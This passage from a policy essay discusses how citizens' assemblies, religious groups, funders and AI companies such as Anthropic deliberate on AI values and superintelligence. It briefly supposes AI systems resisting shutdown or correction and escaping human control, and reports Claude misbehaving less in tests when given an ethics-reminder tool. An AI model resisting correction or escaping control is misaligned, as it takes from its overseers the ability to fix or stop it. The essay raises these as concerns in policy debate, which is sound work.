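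Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider abortion, which the constitution then banned in almost all cases. The assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge, spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017, and the Irish Catholic bishops were among the groups that addressed it. In the final votes, 64 per cent wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed to repeal the ban, and a new law took effect in January 2019. The process took 26 months, only a little longer than New York's AI law took, even though people had much stronger moral and religious convictions about abortion. But the Irish had been arguing about abortion for decades, so the assembly did not have to introduce them to the subject.

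Assemblies on AI have had less effect. Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, before the assembly had finished. Belgium could have avoided this by starting a year earlier. A national assembly on superintelligence would also leave out most of the people at risk, who live in other countries.

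AI might shorten deliberation. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a program that reads participants' opinions, drafts a statement the whole group might accept, and revises it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. A wise assembly on superintelligence would still hesitate to let an AI company's program draft its conclusions, even if they seemed fair. Members would also lose anything they may learn from drafting a statement with someone they disagree with.

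### Grants for religious communities

All these methods work better if the participants already know something about AI. The Future of Life Institute has been trying to prepare religious communities since at least 2024. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* estimates that about 84 per cent of people follow a traditional religion and observes that strategic discussions of AI largely leave out their views.

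The institute has held or joined meetings on several continents. In November 2024 it helped Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders meet in Abuja. In July 2025 it supported a two-day consultation of 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi. That September it worked with a Hindu organisation on an event in Haridwar, in northern India.

The Future of Life Institute then offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to a total of $1.5 million, according to its *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges*. Applications closed in February 2026, and the institute planned to decide in May. It lists 16 projects, but not the amount each received. They include a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, training for Reform rabbis, and work on red lines by a network of about 350 churches from more than 120 countries. A separate notice, the institute's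 *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026), records $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint project.

A network of 350 churches could reach millions of worshippers, but it will not have prepared them until its members use the material. The institute favours projects that can show an impact within a year, so the first results should appear in 2027.

### A curriculum for churches and mosques

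One project from an earlier round of grants has finished its material. AI and Faith, an interfaith network of scholars and technologists, worked on it with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank. In October 2025, IST's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced a plan to write one course for evangelical Christians and another for Muslims, and to try them in churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle.

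The courses are free and have five units each, on subjects from how AI works to what the group's own tradition teaches about it. The Christian course takes five to ten hours and the Muslim course seven and a half to ten. In the last unit, participants decide how to apply what they have learned. The organisers expect them to reach different conclusions and hope that some will go on to join public debates about policy.

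Vish and Khan (2026), in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, wrote in late June that trials of the courses were still to come, with publication due in November. That left the organisers about four months to test and revise the courses. *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, by AI and Faith and IST, credits eight local partners, including the Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and the Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena. The organisers used feedback from these groups to set the length of the sessions. The organisers give no attendance figures and no measure of what people learned, so it is too early to say whether the courses work. A simple test would be to ask participants before and after the course to explain why a machine might resist being switched off.

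The budget was probably $242,981. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) lists a grant of that amount to IST in July 2025, but does not name the project. If that was the budget, each of the eight trial groups cost about $30,000. The cost per group will fall quickly if other congregations take up the courses, since the writing is already paid for.

### The G20 Interfaith Forum's recommendations

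The G20 Interfaith Forum brings religious leaders together each year to advise the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. It had discussed AI since 2023 but made no formal recommendations on it until May 2026. Richardson and two other lead writers drafted the six recommendations in *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (2026). Under these recommendations, religious communities would teach people about AI and develop tests of how accurately models describe their traditions. Governments would protect religious freedom in AI policy, refuse legal personhood to AI systems, set up a task force on children's well-being, and create international standards with regulators to oversee them.

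None of the six recommendations mentions superintelligence. The fourth recommendation to governments lists seven demands, including a ban on autonomous weapons and cheap access to AI for poorer countries, without indicating which matters most. Richardson does identify a weakness that Marchant would recognise, which is that the G7 countries agreed on principles for advanced AI at Hiroshima in 2023 but created no institution to turn them into standards. Wadsworth reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity* that the religious leaders and scholars who discussed the draft at Georgetown University on 26 May also wanted enforceable constraints.

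The forum planned to revise the draft for its annual meeting in Salt Lake City in October, which drew people from more than 50 countries and 35 religious traditions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the G20 Should Listen to Faith Leaders in Utah*. But the G20 (2026) had published its own AI objectives on 2 September, six weeks before the meeting. They open with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. The forum could still try to influence the December summit in Miami, but it has no formal vote there. Its co-chair, Katherine Marshall, told participants, "We seek seats at a table" (Berkley Center, *raising religious and interfaith voices on the global agenda*, 2026). A forum without a vote needs to finish its advice before officials start drafting.

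### Does the funding steer the conclusions?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and pays religious groups to consider whether there should be one, so critics can reasonably ask how independent the groups' answers are. The institute lists The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, as a recipient, and the title of WORLD's *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* (2026) suggests how such money can look to other evangelicals. "Anti-AI" is a poor description of the institute, which supports AI tools that people can control.

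The institute could influence the results without telling anyone what to write. It chooses which groups to fund, and it directs applicants to its own position on AI "to assess alignment". Every proposal must name moral red lines, so a scholar who suspected that superintelligence was permissible would have difficulty writing one. Groups with longer projects receive only the first year's money up front, which gives them a reason not to disappoint the institute. Campaigners could present the groups' statements as independent religious support.

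Defenders can point out that the institute lets each group choose its own red lines and bars recipients from spending the money on lobbying. The curriculum's organisers disclose who paid for it. Several communities already had views on AI before the grants began, including the Southern Baptists, who published theirs in 2019.

The groups' output also counts against a crude version of the charge. William Jones, who runs the institute's religions initiative, was one of the three lead writers of the G20 Interfaith Forum's draft, yet the draft made no recommendation on superintelligence. The Gospel Coalition's project concerns the theologically sound use of AI. In September 2025 Paolo Benanti led a working group at the Vatican that included the institute's president, Max Tegmark. The group appealed to Pope Leo for a prohibition on superintelligence, but his encyclical, eight months later, gave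 the subject little attention. The similarity between Benanti's own conditions and the institute's is harder to interpret, because he may have adopted the institute's ideas or developed them with it.

Other funders also attach conditions. Heinzekehr, in *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI*, describes grants of more than $800,000 from the University of Notre Dame to 12 organisations, chosen from over 160 applicants. The money came from the Lilly Endowment, and every recipient must use the university's framework of Christian values. A framework of values leaves open what a group will conclude about superintelligence, whereas a required red line rules out at least the conclusion that nothing should be forbidden.

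Other funders also provide plenty of money for work on religion and AI. The University of Oxford received £1.6 million from the John Templeton Foundation for theological research on AI, more than the institute's whole religious programme. Through *Cultivating and Communicating Deeper Exchanges Between Religion and Technology*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation provides $259,662 for a project at a Jewish centre in the United States. But most of the Notre Dame grants are for schools and pastors, and few funders seem to pay religious groups specifically to consider whether anyone should build a superintelligence. The institute's money probably has its greatest influence on that question, because some groups would not consider it without the funding.

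The best remedy would be for the institute to pay a second group in the same tradition to criticise each statement. The institute could also publish the amounts it gives and promise to renew the funding whatever the group concludes. It would lose little by this if its arguments are as good as it believes, and religious support for a ban would be more useful to it afterwards.

### What hurried deliberation loses

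Funders who prefer results within a year tend to favour organisations that can speak without asking their members, although members' consent gives a religious statement much of its authority. A website can produce a podcast series in a few months, but a church whose bishops must consult their clergy and people cannot reach a considered position that quickly.

Consent also takes time because people have to understand what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse. Participants at Georgetown complained that AI companies never asked authors for permission to train models on their work. Asking would have been slower, but the participants thought it was feasible. A referendum on superintelligence next month would produce an answer, but many voters would be hearing the arguments for the first time.

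The history of the American Quakers shows that slow deliberation can win compliance but also prolong harm. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers against slavery. Quaker meetings do not vote, and they act only when the people present reach unity. The preacher John Woolman spent years visiting slaveholders to persuade them one by one, and in 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting finally forbade its members to own slaves. Most of the remaining slaveholders complied, because by then the community largely agreed. But Quakers had kept people enslaved during those 88 years, and the enslaved had no say in the meetings.

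A community deciding about AI should ask both whether its members are ready and who would be harmed by waiting. It could act on a provisional judgement and record the dissent. The rabbis who compiled the Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, preserved rejected opinions, partly so that a later court could rely on them. A synod could likewise print the minority's reasons beside a resolution that expires after three years.

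Provisional decisions are safe only when people can reverse them. A church or government that hurriedly opposed superintelligence could change its position later, although people would have missed any benefits in the meantime. If it hurriedly approved a system that then escaped human control, it might be unable to undo the decision.

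## Should religious and ethical thinkers help to set the values of AI models?

Churches and legislatures would have less catching up to do if some of the deliberation took place inside AI companies while engineers were still training a model. A company can retrain a model without waiting for a vote, so advice it accepts could affect millions of conversations within months. But it can also ignore the advice, and outsiders may never find out. Anthropic has done the most, at least in public, to seek the views of religious leaders and ethicists.

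### How a written statement of values shapes a model

A language model picks up many ways of reasoning and behaving, good and bad, from the human writing it learns from, and its developers then train it to favour some of them. Anthropic does this partly with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. The January 2026 version is 84 pages long, according to Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that the company uses it to create training data and to rank responses. In outline:

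1. Claude writes practice material based on the constitution, such as conversations in which its principles matter.
2. A model compares possible answers to the same question and ranks them by how well they fit the constitution.
3. Further training makes Claude more likely to give answers like the higher-ranked ones.

If training repeatedly ranks tactful honesty above flattery when users ask about hopeless business plans, Claude should become more honest about other things too, including some that Anthropic's constitution for the model doesn't mention. Anthropic therefore explains its reasons for most principles and keeps absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, to a minimum. But *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that the model may not always live up to the document, so a theologian could improve the text without improving the model.

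### Who has advised Anthropic?

The philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were the lead authors of the January version. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also credits Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah and several Claude models. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the 15 outside reviewers named in the document were Catholic clergy. One was Brendan McGuire, a Californian pastor with a degree in computer science. The other was Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's department for culture and education, which had helped to write *Antiqua et nova* a year earlier.

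Larger meetings followed. In late March 2026 about 15 Christian thinkers spent two days with Anthropic's staff. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving and whether an AI could be a "child of God", among other questions (Business Report, 2026). A meeting in late April included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* that a Hindu monk also advised the company. By May, Anthropic had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

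Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes asking what it means for an AI to be good, and how its character could hold up under pressure instead of giving way to flattery. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a second purpose, to raise the possibility that Claude is conscious. Over dinner in San Francisco, Rabbi Mois Navon, who wrote a dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, realised that his hosts were "relating to it like a conscious being". The reporter interviewed 20 of the thinkers involved, many of whom had arrived sceptical and left willing to take the question seriously.

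OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to a separate gathering in New York that spring, the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it and plans others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Arab Times' *Religion Emerges as Unlikely Guide in Push for Ethical AI* (2026) lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint participants. Joanna Shields, a project partner and former Google and Facebook executive, hopes the project will eventually produce principles that companies will follow. Gizmodo found no clear result from the first meeting.

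### What changed as a result?

No published evidence shows that the 2026 meetings changed Claude's constitution. Anthropic published the new version in January, before the meetings, so only earlier consultations could have influenced it. In May the company wrote that it hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution and the values it trains into Claude, but it did not identify any passage it had changed. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist who attended in March, told Scientific American that people had wondered "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

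Anthropic does report one experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked to its staff about how mentors can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before taking an important action and misbehaved markedly less in several of the company's tests.

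Anthropic gave no figures, and its researchers had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. They could find out by giving Claude a tool that returns an irrelevant sentence. If Claude behaved just as well with that tool, the reminder's moral content would not explain the improvement.

### Olah and the encyclical

Olah leads the research team that studies what happens inside Claude. He grew up among evangelicals in Toronto and has since left Christianity. In autumn 2025 he began contacting religious thinkers because he thought the world would be safer if AI models could be made to choose goodness. On 25 May 2026 he sat alongside Pope Leo XIV on the panel that presented *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican.

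In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) admitted that every leading AI company, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for outside critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He wanted the Church's help in working out how to share the gains from AI with poor countries, what a good human life would look like once AI is everywhere, and what AI models are. On the question of what models are, he said his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant.

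Leo wrote in the encyclical that AI systems do not understand what they produce. Hale (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Olah saw an advance copy days before the launch and proposed withdrawing because of the encyclical's position on machine consciousness. Anthropic also lobbied the pope's advisers, but Leo did not change his position.

Critics complained before the launch that the Vatican was giving a large company its approval. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) that the companies would "love to co-opt religious communities". Andrea Ciucci, an official at the Pontifical Academy for Life, answered that people who create a technology are responsible for it, "so we need to talk to them".

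The evidence of co-option is mixed. The newspaper noticed that Leo describes AI as something that "grows" on a structure its programmers build, as Anthropic does. That may be a sign of influence, but the description is also reasonably accurate. Having Olah on the panel did not deter Leo on the points where he and the company had most reason to disagree, such as machine consciousness and the concentration of power.

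### What could religious advisers contribute?

Advisers who join before a model's release avoid part of Collingridge's dilemma, because the model is still fairly easy to change and few people depend on it. They may also have the only chance to influence how it behaves in private conversations, since legislators cannot easily write rules for situations such as comforting a widow.

Religious communities also have long experience of moral formation, the gradual shaping of a person's character. Anthropic is interested in shaping character too, because it cannot write a rule for every situation Claude will meet. Religious traditions offer techniques for this as well as doctrines. Jesuits, for example, have stopped every day since the sixteenth century to review their own conduct, which is a little like using Anthropic's reminder tool. Developers can test whether such techniques make a machine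 behave better without settling whether it has any virtue.

Shields argues that religious leaders should have a voice because they have billions of followers and experience of looking after people's "moral safety". Without them, a company in San Francisco would hear mostly from people like its own staff. However, the invited thinkers are not delegates of their communities. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that many had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and that key parts of many conversations had to stay confidential. A bishop therefore could not fully report back to a diocese or consult its members about what was discussed.

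### What do the companies gain?

The companies gain publicity and possibly allies. According to The Washington Post's *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*, some Christians at the March meeting first wondered whether Anthropic wanted political support. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to allow its technology in autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Catholic theologian Charles Camosy co-wrote a brief supporting Anthropic, though a Catholic could easily have opposed those uses without the company's encouragement.

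Green rejected the charge of "ethics washing" and found the staff sincere. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended another meeting, was impressed by how seriously they engaged with religion. But Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may be better to judge companies by what they do and what their business model rewards than to guess at their intentions. Her test is better because a sincere company can still drop good advice that would cost it money. At the Vatican, Olah said much the same about incentives.

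Advocates of AI regulation were also sceptical of the New York roundtable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). Shields had said there that "regulation can't keep up with this". If politicians accept that as a reason to leave the matter to companies and clergy, the meetings will make binding rules less likely. This risk is avoidable, because a bishop who advises Anthropic can also lobby for a law, provided that the confidentiality agreement allows the bishop to say enough.

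The choice of topic is harder to correct. Someone who is asked how to make Claude good may spend two days on that question without discussing whether Anthropic should build Claude's successors. Olah told the Vatican that religious leaders shared a conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to discuss whether it should be built at all.

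Some secular people object to religious advisers altogether. Several readers who replied to Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* wanted only secular ethics, and one called religious belief "blind" and "ignorant". A few comments do not show how common that view is, but the Pew Research Center counted about 1.9 billion people without a religion in 2020, almost a quarter of humanity. Anthropic hardly excludes secular people. Philosophers on its staff led the writing of the constitution, and the company says it has consulted humanists too. The objection would be stronger against a roundtable where only religious groups drew up principles for everyone.

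### An example: assisted dying

Religious advisers also disagree with one another. Suppose a woman in Canada with terminal cancer asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to request an assisted death, which has been legal there since 2016. The Catholic Church teaches that it would be gravely wrong, and almost all Muslim jurists agree. The United Church of Canada, a large Protestant denomination, announced in 2017 that it was not opposed in principle to terminally ill people choosing an assisted death. Many secular humanists have campaigned for the right to choose one.

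A developer could train the model to deal with her question in at least four ways:

| Approach | What the woman gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone's moral views | The same answer as everyone else | Someone has to choose the weights |
| Follow her stated religion | Its official teaching | She may be asking because she doubts it |
| Describe several views fairly | The arguments, without a verdict | She may want more help than that |
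| Start from what the traditions share | Practical help first, then the disagreement | The final question remains open |

Sam Altman suggested something like the first approach in 2025, when he said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). An average that counts every person equally would give some 2.3 billion Christians about 150 times as much influence as 15 million Jews, but one that counts every religion equally would give each Jew about 150 times as much influence as each Christian. Moral views are also hard to average. Someone who believes that assisted dying is murder thinks it wholly wrong, and a compromise with people who accept it might be a position that nobody holds.

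A reader of Scientific American proposed the second approach, with a "Claude the Imam" and a "Claude the Rabbi" for different users. That would respect a Muslim who wants to know what Islamic law requires. But "Christian" covers the Catholic Church and the United Church of Canada, and plenty of believers disagree with their own leaders. The anthropologist Webb Keane warns in Fortune against treating religion as a rule book, an idea that comes mainly from traditions based on scripture. Some Jains near the end of life, for example, take a vow to fast until death, with a teacher's permission and after long spiritual preparation, and they deny that this is suicide. A model with only a list of rules, including one against suicide, would give a Jain poor guidance.

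Anthropic's policy is closest to the third approach, since the company wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". This lets the woman decide for herself, but it is not fully neutral. A Catholic might object to seeing assisted death listed next to palliative care as one more option, and a humanist might object if Claude left it out.

The fourth approach is probably the best. Traditions that forbid assisted dying often allow a patient to refuse burdensome treatment that would only prolong dying. Pope Pius XII allowed this in 1957, and also accepted pain relief that might shorten life as a side effect. The model could therefore ask what she fears most, explain how doctors can control pain, and encourage her to talk to them and to people she trusts. Few of the model's advisers would object to any of this. If she still wants to know whether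 an assisted death would be wrong, the model could set out the disagreement and, if she asks, explain her own tradition's reasoning.

Even so, someone at the company has to choose among these approaches, and that choice will shape the answers given to millions of people with similar questions.

### Is a more moral AI enough?

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is. Together with what he writes elsewhere in the encyclical about the power of the companies, the argument runs roughly like this:

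1. An AI system carries the values of the people who design and train it.
2. To make it more moral, they first have to decide what counts as moral.
3. Only a few companies can train the leading models, and the people affected have no vote in their decisions.
4. Therefore a company could make its model more moral and still have power over other people that nobody gave it.

The argument applies even if the companies have good values. The subjects of a good king still depend on him remaining good, and on his heirs. Anthropic could likewise write an admirable constitution this year and weaken it next year under pressure from investors. A well-behaved model could even increase the company's power, because people will take more advice from a model they trust.

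Mistakes would also spread further. If one doctor or priest gives bad advice about dying, other people can get better advice elsewhere. An error in a popular model's training could affect everyone who asks it about dying, and few of them would know that others had received the same answer.

One reply is that somebody has to decide, because no developer can train a useful chatbot without preferring some answers to others. A small group also settles doctrine in Leo's own Church, but Catholics accept that group's authority as part of their faith, and popes see themselves as handing on a teaching they did not invent. People who use a chatbot at work, by contrast, may not have chosen it and have usually never heard of its constitution.

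A more serious objection is that a wider public might choose worse values. Majorities have supported slavery and persecution, and a small group of thoughtful philosophers might do better than a referendum. This is a good reason to have some protections, such as those for minorities, that a simple majority cannot override. But it does not show that a company should choose those protections, and the philosophers would be more likely to notice their mistakes if other people could challenge them.

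Consultation does little to answer Leo's objection. Fifteen reviewers or a few dozen scholars may improve the constitution, but Anthropic chose them and can reject whatever they recommend. Replacing its philosophers with bishops would not help either, since a small group would still be setting the model's values.

In 2023 Anthropic tried a broader method, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's suggestions. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with the company's own. Researchers trained a small model on each constitution and found that the one trained on the public's version was less biased on a standard test and about as capable. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to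 the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The meetings with religious thinkers have not yet led to a documented change. But the public exercise included only Americans, and Anthropic still decided which principle to use.

Fully meeting the objection would require giving people outside Anthropic some power to make it change course. In the meantime, Anthropic could publish the advice it receives and explain why it accepts or rejects each recommendation, as governments often do after a public consultation. It could also limit confidentiality to technical secrets, so that the scholars could criticise it in public, as Olah asked the Church to do.

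The choice of values for a superintelligence might be permanent. If engineers gave it the values of a few people and it then resisted correction, everyone else might never get another chance to object.
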